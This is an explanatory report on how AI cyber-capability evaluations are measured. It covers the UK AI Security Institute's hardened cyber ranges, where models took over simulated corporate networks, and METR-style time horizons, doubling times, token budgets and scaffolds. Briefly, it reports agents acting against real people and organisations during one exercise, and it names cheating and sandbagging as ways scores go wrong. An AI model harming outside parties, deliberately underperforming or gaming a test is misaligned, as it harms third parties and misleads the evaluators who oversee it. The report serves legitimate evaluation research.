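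AISI therefore concluded from the first Mythos checkpoint's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody had already gained access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

As with RepliBench's simplified tasks, failure on such a range is stronger evidence than success, but the best models were beginning to succeed. AISI recognised in April that ranges without defences would soon no longer show differences between the best models. It planned new ones with active monitoring, real-time responses to intrusions, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

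### Zero Energy

UK AISI has since built harder ranges. In July 2026 it compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs by seven models. It later disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during this exercise. The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

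Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route through it planted by its designers. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity authority, helped review its security. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The agent started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines.

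OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the test infrastructure stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. So the range went from impossible to fully solved with no model in between, and success rates can't separate the two that solved it. Time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The "five hours" in the headline of Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is presumably the fastest run.)

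A range with no planted attack route is harder to score and to time. AISI has no set steps to count, so it learns less from a failed run. Experts also can't easily estimate how long the attack should take, because nobody knows in advance how it will go. But success on such a range is stronger evidence of an agent's ability. An agent could succeed on The Last Ones by finding what the designers had hidden, while Zero Energy required models to form hypotheses about the defences, test them, and build or repair their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

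Zero Energy still has no active defenders. Its protective software runs automatically, and no person or AI system investigates alerts or shuts an intruder out. This is a large omission when the median attack lasts 15 hours, because a real security team would have had most of a day to notice. Zorz reports other limits that AISI disclosed:

- AISI had switched off a set of Windows security features because they worked badly on the simulated machines.
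- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, as the designers had intended.

The configuration mistake gave the agents more access than AISI intended, so a completed run doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

Some differences from a real company may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy has no employees to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that most organisations accumulate and that often give attackers a way in. It also runs entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual now that most organisations depend on cloud services. Some real networks may therefore be easier to attack. AISI also thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved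 the results. However, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, which members of the public would still face.

Zero Energy thus supports a stronger claim than The Last Ones did. By December 2026, two models could take over a small, fairly well-secured network without human help, by routes nobody had prepared, as long as no one was there to respond. AISI has also tried models on a real system, its own cloud platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for configuration errors. This is a defender's task, and an intruder must do more than find errors, but the platform has the cloud services that Zero Energy lacks.

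## Turning runs into success rates, time horizons and growth rates

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in every run, but most results are less clear-cut. A typical model solves some tasks every time, others only sometimes, and the rest never. Testers summarise these results as a success rate, and combine success rates on tasks of different lengths into a time horizon. They then use the time horizons of successive models to estimate how fast models are improving.

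### Averaging over tasks

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute normally ran each model ten times on each task. It calculated a success rate for each task, such as 0.3 for three successes, and averaged these rates. The error bars show the standard error, which measures how much the average would typically change with a different set of similar tasks. It equals the standard deviation of the task rates (their typical spread around the average) divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

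Suppose a model attempts eight tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 10, 9, 7, 4, 2, 0 and 0 times. Its average success rate is 52.5%. The standard deviation of the eight rates is 43 percentage points, and dividing that by the square root of eight gives a standard error of 15 points. The model's true average on tasks of this kind could easily be 40% or 65%.

Treating the 80 attempts as independent would give a standard error of less than 6 points, which is far too small. An agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so repeated attempts add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured this effect in METR's data on software tasks. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a simple statistical model that assumed independent attempts predicted about 60%. In the example,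 running each task 100 times would barely reduce the standard error, but using 32 tasks instead of eight would roughly halve it.

A tester who wants to know which of two models is better should compare them task by task, because this can reveal a difference even when the error bars are large. Suppose a second model succeeds 10, 10, 10, 9, 6, 4, 1 and 0 times on the same eight tasks. Its average is 62.5%, also with a standard error of 15 points, so the two averages seem indistinguishable. But the second model did at least as well as the first on every task. Its average lead was 10 points, with a standard error of only 3.3, because the differences vary much less from task to task than the success rates do.

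### What ten runs can settle

A cyber range is a single large task, so there are no task rates to average. The tester has only a count, such as three successes in ten runs, and can use a 95% Wilson interval to find which true success rates could plausibly have produced it. The interval contains every rate whose predicted result is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from that rate. For three successes in ten runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%.

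| Result | Model and range | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 76–100% |

Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but a model that finishes one run in five would also fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap across much of their length. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The intervals account only for chance variation between runs on one network, and more runs on it would not show how the model would do on another.

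### Fitting a time horizon

Success rates are hard to compare across test suites, since 50% on easy tasks may mean less than 20% on hard ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method for converting them into human working time. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent they then fitted a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

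success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, meaning the value of t at which the probability of success is one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues chose the h and β that best matched each agent's results. Because only the ratio of t to h matters, going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

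The same curve gives the time horizon at other success rates. An 80% chance means four successes for every failure, and the curve reaches those odds when (h/t)^β equals 4. The 80% horizon is therefore h divided by 4^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the curve predicts:

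| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A report can therefore correctly give this model's horizon as either two hours or 24 minutes. In its spring 2026 analysis, AISI uses the 80% threshold. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its narrow suite and the agent has AISI's usual token limit. METR, using its first task suite, measured a 50% horizon of about two hours for the same model on software tasks. The different thresholds could account for most of that gap.

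A model can consistently solve some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

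This method can't reliably measure time horizons at very high success rates. For the model in the table, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 35 seconds. But *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers another curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. With the same 50% horizon of two hours, that curve gives an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of 104 seconds, about three times the logistic figure. Researchers would need a great many tasks to tell which curve is right. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Almost all of them would have to be free of faults, because no model could reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass.

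The choice of curve also affects the 50% horizon, and better results can even lower it. METR (2026) tested this in March with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Alexander Barry changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The model's few failures on these easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

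### Doubling times

To estimate growth, testers take each model that was the best when it was released, plot the logarithm of its time horizon against its release date, and fit a straight line. A straight line means that the horizon grows by the same percentage each month, and its slope gives the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and 80% thresholds. In February 2026, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. A one-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in two years at the slower rate, and to 34 hours at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

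The eight-month estimate covers growth since early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Because the periods differ, the estimates don't show that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. The UK AI Security Institute also called eight months an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the horizon was doubling at least that fast. For some older models, it tested a later checkpoint but used the original release date. This makes early models look more capable than they were at the time, so it may have made growth look slower than it was.

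METR's software estimates depend on the starting date in the same way. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. AISI calculated its own figure from METR's results to match its cyber trend as closely as possible.

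| Estimate | Period | Horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, software | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, software | 2023 to late 2025 | 50% | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, software | 2024 to late 2025 | 50% | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber | Early 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
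| AISI, from METR's software data | Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The last figure leaves out Mythos Preview; including it shortens the doubling time to four months. AISI's cyber trend is similar to METR's software trend, which is some evidence that neither comes from a quirk of one set of tasks. But METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, and AISI took its method from METR, so any flaw in the method would affect both trends.

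METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, which is about right for models since 2023, but the original paper reported seven months.

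### Why growth rates are firmer than horizons

Testers use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a time horizon. AISI draws a new suite at random from its own tasks, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the runs on each task and refits the curve. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the error band. These bands are often wide. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a band from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In his post for METR, Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

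The doubling time is more certain than the horizons because many errors change every model's horizon by a similar proportion, which hardly affects the slope. If a suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, for instance, every model that attempts them will seem better than it is.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, supports this. It tried different treatments of human times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

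Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The models had not changed, so a reader comparing old and new doubling times should first check whether the tasks are the same.

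AISI also has few models to fit its line to, so it left out each in turn to test whether any one was driving the result. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. The test rules out dependence on a single outlier, but not an error in the tasks themselves, such as overestimated human times for the longest ones.

### When models outgrow the test

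Mythos Preview has a perfect record on AISI's six longest cyber tasks, the longest of which is 12 hours. This result is consistent with a success rate that falls sharply just after 12 hours or one that stays high until 1,000 hours. To find an upper limit on a model's time horizon, testers need tasks that the model fails. Without them, they can only conclude that the horizon is probably at least a certain length.

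Even the lower limit is loose with so few tasks. If Mythos Preview could reliably solve only 61% of all possible cyber tasks of this length, it could still plausibly get six out of six. Its results on shorter tasks make a figure that low less likely, but only if the curve has the right shape. AISI gives both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 very large upper error bars for this reason. It can measure their horizons at all only because it limits tokens, which makes the models fail more often. The evidence that the two models are above the earlier trend is therefore much better than the evidence for how far above it they are.

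METR reached the same limit a few months earlier. It estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark. METR had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January 2026, but METR (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated in a progress report covering February. Since adding Mythos Preview in May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

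Near the ceiling, a few tasks can change a model's result. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven when METR excluded the tasks it had published, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR thought the scores were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere, and took the drop as a sign of how noisy the measurement had become.

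A ceiling can also distort the growth rate. If testers leave out models that they can't measure, the trend stops at the last measurable model and misses any later acceleration. If they instead record the time horizon of each such model as the length of the longest task, the trend flattens and progress seems to stop. Testers can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but experts need more time to build and check each one.

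### The dispute over time horizons

Some critics object to claims that METR itself rejects. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also does not show which jobs to hand over to agents. In his post for METR, Kwa points out that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours may be far too unreliable for one-hour tasks of this kind.

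Other critics say METR has too little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, points out that frontier models' horizons rose from about one hour to four that year, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The post argues that this is far too few to support conclusions about individual models or about when AI will reach human level. Kwa largely concedes the point about individual models but defends the long-run trend. That trend covers task lengths that differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in one part of the range have little effect on the slope. This defence is good for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the steeper trends since 2023 or 2024, which depend on a much narrower range and fewer models.

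Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty from how AI models had done on it and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted a direct estimate of each model's ability, suitably rescaled, instead of its time horizon, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

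Their finding matters most for older models, because their method and METR's give nearly the same curves for the strongest ones. But they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with task length beyond a day. Testers who add tasks of 40 or 100 hours could find another flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder and a small improvement in the model would produce a huge jump in its horizon. Plotting each task's difficulty against the time it takes a human would reveal this before testers announce a new doubling time.

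The most serious doubt is whether horizons measured on tidy tasks carry over to real work. The tasks METR used for its chart were mostly self-contained, with a program to check the answer. In other fields, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Its November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

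Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's other comparisons imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam derived the longer horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

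Some of the difference may also come from whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on real problems in METR's code and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the companies measured tasks by how long their experienced staff take, their horizons would be much shorter than METR's for the same ability. Even a factor of 18 would not fully explain a factor of 33, so Naam's comparison probably reflects a real gap between benchmarks and everyday research.

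This gap may be smaller for hacking. Real attackers, like agents in AISI's tests, usually learn quickly whether an attack has worked, and they are often new to the network. They can't tell as easily whether the defenders have noticed them, and AISI's narrow tasks don't test whether an agent would be noticed.

Predictions based on time horizons are more doubtful than the measurements. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumptions about how growth will speed up moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Simple extrapolation is also sensitive to the doubling time. If the 80% cyber horizon started at Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it would reach a working month, or 167 hours, in spring 2029 with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, and at the end of 2031 with its doubling time of eight months. AISI says that its fitted curve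 is not a prediction, and its narrow suite has no tasks long enough to check such a prediction.

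## Setting the compute limit and the tools

AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies when the agent can process at most 2.5 million tokens per task. With a higher limit, the model would probably finish more tasks and have a longer horizon. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as distinct from the computing used to train it. Testers usually limit test-time compute in tokens, but some limit time, money or the number of steps instead.

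### A score is one point on a curve

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and the tester stops each at 10 million tokens. If 30 runs have succeeded by 1 million tokens, 42 by 3 million and 55 by 10 million, the tester could correctly report a success rate of 30%, 42% or 55%, depending on the limit. Plotting successes against tokens gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the last point, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do.

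On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's experiment were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

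Low token limits used to affect test results less. Older models often lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the model's performance. According to AISI and Irregular, this changed with models released from November 2025, which can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow.

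McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same is true outside hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added existing AISI results from the narrow cyber tasks and The Last Ones, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on each task in the five main benchmarks. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had received the answer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with the model's own summary.

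The table gives the average gain from raising the limit above what published tests typically allow. McFadyen and colleagues started from the highest published limit where those limits vary.

| Benchmark | Content | Typical limit, tokens | Raised to | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
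| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the benchmarks in the two software rows rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, without specifying whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. This seems to contradict those rows, mainly because the comparisons start from different token limits. Most of the improvement comes below the highest limits in common use, so a tester misses a lot by allowing only 1 million tokens but little by allowing 10 million.

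On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program it has written or try to exploit a weakness it has found in a server, but it has no similar way to test its answer to a medical question. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious because an unsuitable scaffold or the automated grader could also have hidden a gain.

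### One long attempt or several short ones

A tester can use 50 million tokens on one run or divide them among ten. Short runs give the agent fresh starts, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad plan. But extra attempts don't help if every run ends before the agent could finish. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so three runs of 10 million would probably all fail, while one run of 30 million might succeed.

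McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains were smaller on Terminal-Bench, from 66% to 72%, and on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, at about three points. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on Terminal-Bench with a single long run.

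The large gains on knowledge questions are less useful than they look, because somebody still has to pick the right answer out of ten. Unlike a hacker, who knows which attempt worked, a patient with ten different diagnoses doesn't know which one is right. The gains also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when the scaffold told it whether it was right, and nine points when it didn't. Testers should therefore give an agent such feedback only if the feedback would also be available in the situation they want to predict.

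### Why a limit hits long tasks first

AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared how long each takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens may therefore be more than enough for a ten-minute task but far too low for a ten-hour one, and failures on the longest tasks may be due more to the limit than to the model's ability.

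As a rule of thumb, AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These round numbers rise faster than the exponent implies, since an hour-long task should take at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The power law may also underestimate the tokens needed for long tasks, because the data leave out tasks that no agent solved within its token limit, which have no minimum token count to plot. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that it has tested only software and hacking tasks.

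### How the limit changes horizons and trends

Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated 80% horizon of the best models on AISI's cyber tasks from about two hours to 14 hours. For one other recent model, the estimate rises from about 40 minutes to four hours. AISI can estimate the horizon at a lower limit by reusing runs made at a higher one and counting any success that came after the lower limit as a failure. This saves money, but it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit.

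The 14-hour figure is less certain than the two-hour one because the suite's longest task in May 2026 was 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate extends the fitted curve past the data. AISI had also said in May that horizons were impossible to calculate without the 2.5 million cap. The conclusion that the higher limit lengthens the horizon several times over is safer than the exact number of hours.

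The limit also changes the growth rate, because a low limit holds newer models back more than older ones. Suppose raising the limit increases an older model's horizon from 15 to 30 minutes and a newer model's from 2 to 14 hours. The newer model is three doublings ahead at the low limit and 4.8 ahead at the high limit, so the trend line through the two models is 60% steeper at the high limit. AISI found the same 60% difference for models released over the past year.

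The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the corresponding doubling times as 67 to 91 days at the low limit and 40 to 50 days at the high one. Over a year, the first range means 16- to 44-fold growth and the second 160- to 560-fold. Both ranges are much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which it also made at the low limit. But the new figures cover only the past year and include GPT-5.5, which had exceeded the earlier trend, so shortening the 4.7 months to allow for the 60% would be a mistake. The growth rates are also a poor basis for predictions because they come from so few models over so short a period.

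Newer models make better use of extra tokens on some kinds of task but not others. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model's score rose with the token budget once the model had begun to solve tasks. This rate was clearly higher for newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but differed little on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the largest useful budget grows over time but that the gain per token follows no consistent trend. AISI's 60% is therefore a result about hacking, and testers in other fields need to measure the effect themselves.

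### Choosing and reporting a limit

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions. As a result, the horizons understate what the models can do, probably by more with each generation. An institute that wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous attack needs a higher limit, since a determined attacker would not stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges and thinks performance would still improve beyond that. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs from scratch.

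A single run is affordable even at a high limit. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, ten runs at each of 70 tasks would cost about $7,000 per model. Irregular, which limits its agents to 1,000 steps, paid under $1 a run for easy tasks and close to $100 for some of the hardest. Time can be a tighter constraint than money, since long runs take many hours and an institute may have only a short period to test a model before its release.

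Irregular proposes choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 runs cost $100 at a low limit and two succeed, which is $50 per success. At a medium limit, they cost $400 and 16 succeed, or $25 per success. At a high limit, they cost $1,000 and 25 succeed, or $40 per success. The medium limit has the lowest cost per success, which is useful for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal. But it produces nine fewer successes than the high limit, so it is the wrong limit for finding out what the model can do.

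Testers can also save money by making fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics and science questions, which are much cheaper and shorter to run than a cyber range. A range with only ten planned runs has fewer that can be cut. Stopping early is also risky when success is rare, because one success may be the most important result of the test, so optstop requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

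AISI wants evaluators to publish the whole capability curve instead of a single score, and to state the limits and rules that produced it. But McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of tests on these benchmarks, including developers' own announcements, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit. To compare generations of models, they recommend giving every model the same wide range of budgets. The low end of the curve then shows what someone with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do.

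AISI is also working to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets that would support a conclusion about what a model can't do. It checks whether a larger budget still lets the model complete new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues used a similar rule for scores, treating a curve as flattened if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, the scores of all ten models they examined on the narrow cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

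A flat curve doesn't prove that a tester has reached the ceiling. On The Last Ones, there were no complete runs at either 10 million or 20 million tokens, so a tester who looked only at complete runs would have stopped too early. Counting completed steps partly guards against this mistake, because that count may continue to rise while complete runs remain at zero. The level at which a curve flattens also matters. Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both levelled off on this range, but Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

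Comparisons between agents and people also need a stated budget. In a July essay on measuring ability, METR (2026) draws agents' performance as levelling off sooner than people's as spending rises, which its author thinks is accurate for most tasks today. An agent could therefore beat an expert when each has a budget equal to the cost of an hour of human work, but lose when the budget covers a month.

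### How much the scaffold matters

The scaffold also changes the score. The UK AI Security Institute compared two kinds of agent on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, over several generations of models. One kind ran the strongest model of the time in a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and the other ran it in the best scaffold built outside the institute. The advantage of the better scaffold peaked in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in the simple loop still scored lower than the previous generation's best agent. The gap had begun to close by late 2025, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

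Evidence from 2026 suggests that a simple scaffold can be good enough for software tasks. In February, METR (2026) compared its own default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. One of METR's scaffolds is the same simple loop, and the other adds an adviser that the model consults before each action. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not have longer time horizons with the companies' products than with METR's scaffolds.

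An apparently opposite result in *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) came mostly from a short time limit. On a repaired version of Terminal-Bench, which limits the time for each task, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to five. Codex had mainly made the models faster, which matters much less when they have more time.

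Scaffolds can also affect costs and rankings. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models and found cases where changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On GAIA, the set of assistant problems that AISI used in 2024, the same change helped some models and hurt others, so using one scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. They mostly compared a single general-purpose scaffold with others built for one benchmark, so the largest effects may not carry over to other tasks. For a test of maximum ability, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best result.

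The choice of scaffold probably matters most when the limit is low. AISI's time-horizon tests use a simple scaffold and a low token limit, so they may understate ability for both reasons. The evidence from Terminal-Bench only partly applies, since a scaffold that saves time doesn't necessarily save tokens.

A tester should at least set the limits high enough for an agent to succeed. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and in about eight of these the computing resources or the setup could make even a correct solution fail. They now require limits at least 1.5 times what the known solution needs. An agent may need far more, because it first has to find the solution. Even on the repaired benchmark, more than half of all failed runs ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. Some of those agents may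 have been close to a solution and others making no progress, and a tester has to read the transcripts to tell which.

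## Checking transcripts before trusting a score

A score counts successful runs, however the agent succeeded. Looking up the answer online gets the same mark as solving the problem, and refusing to start gets the same mark as trying for hours and failing. Cheating therefore makes a score too high, while refusals, broken tools and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) make it too low. Testers find these errors by reviewing transcripts, but a large evaluation produces far more text than people can read.

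### Runs in which the agent never tried

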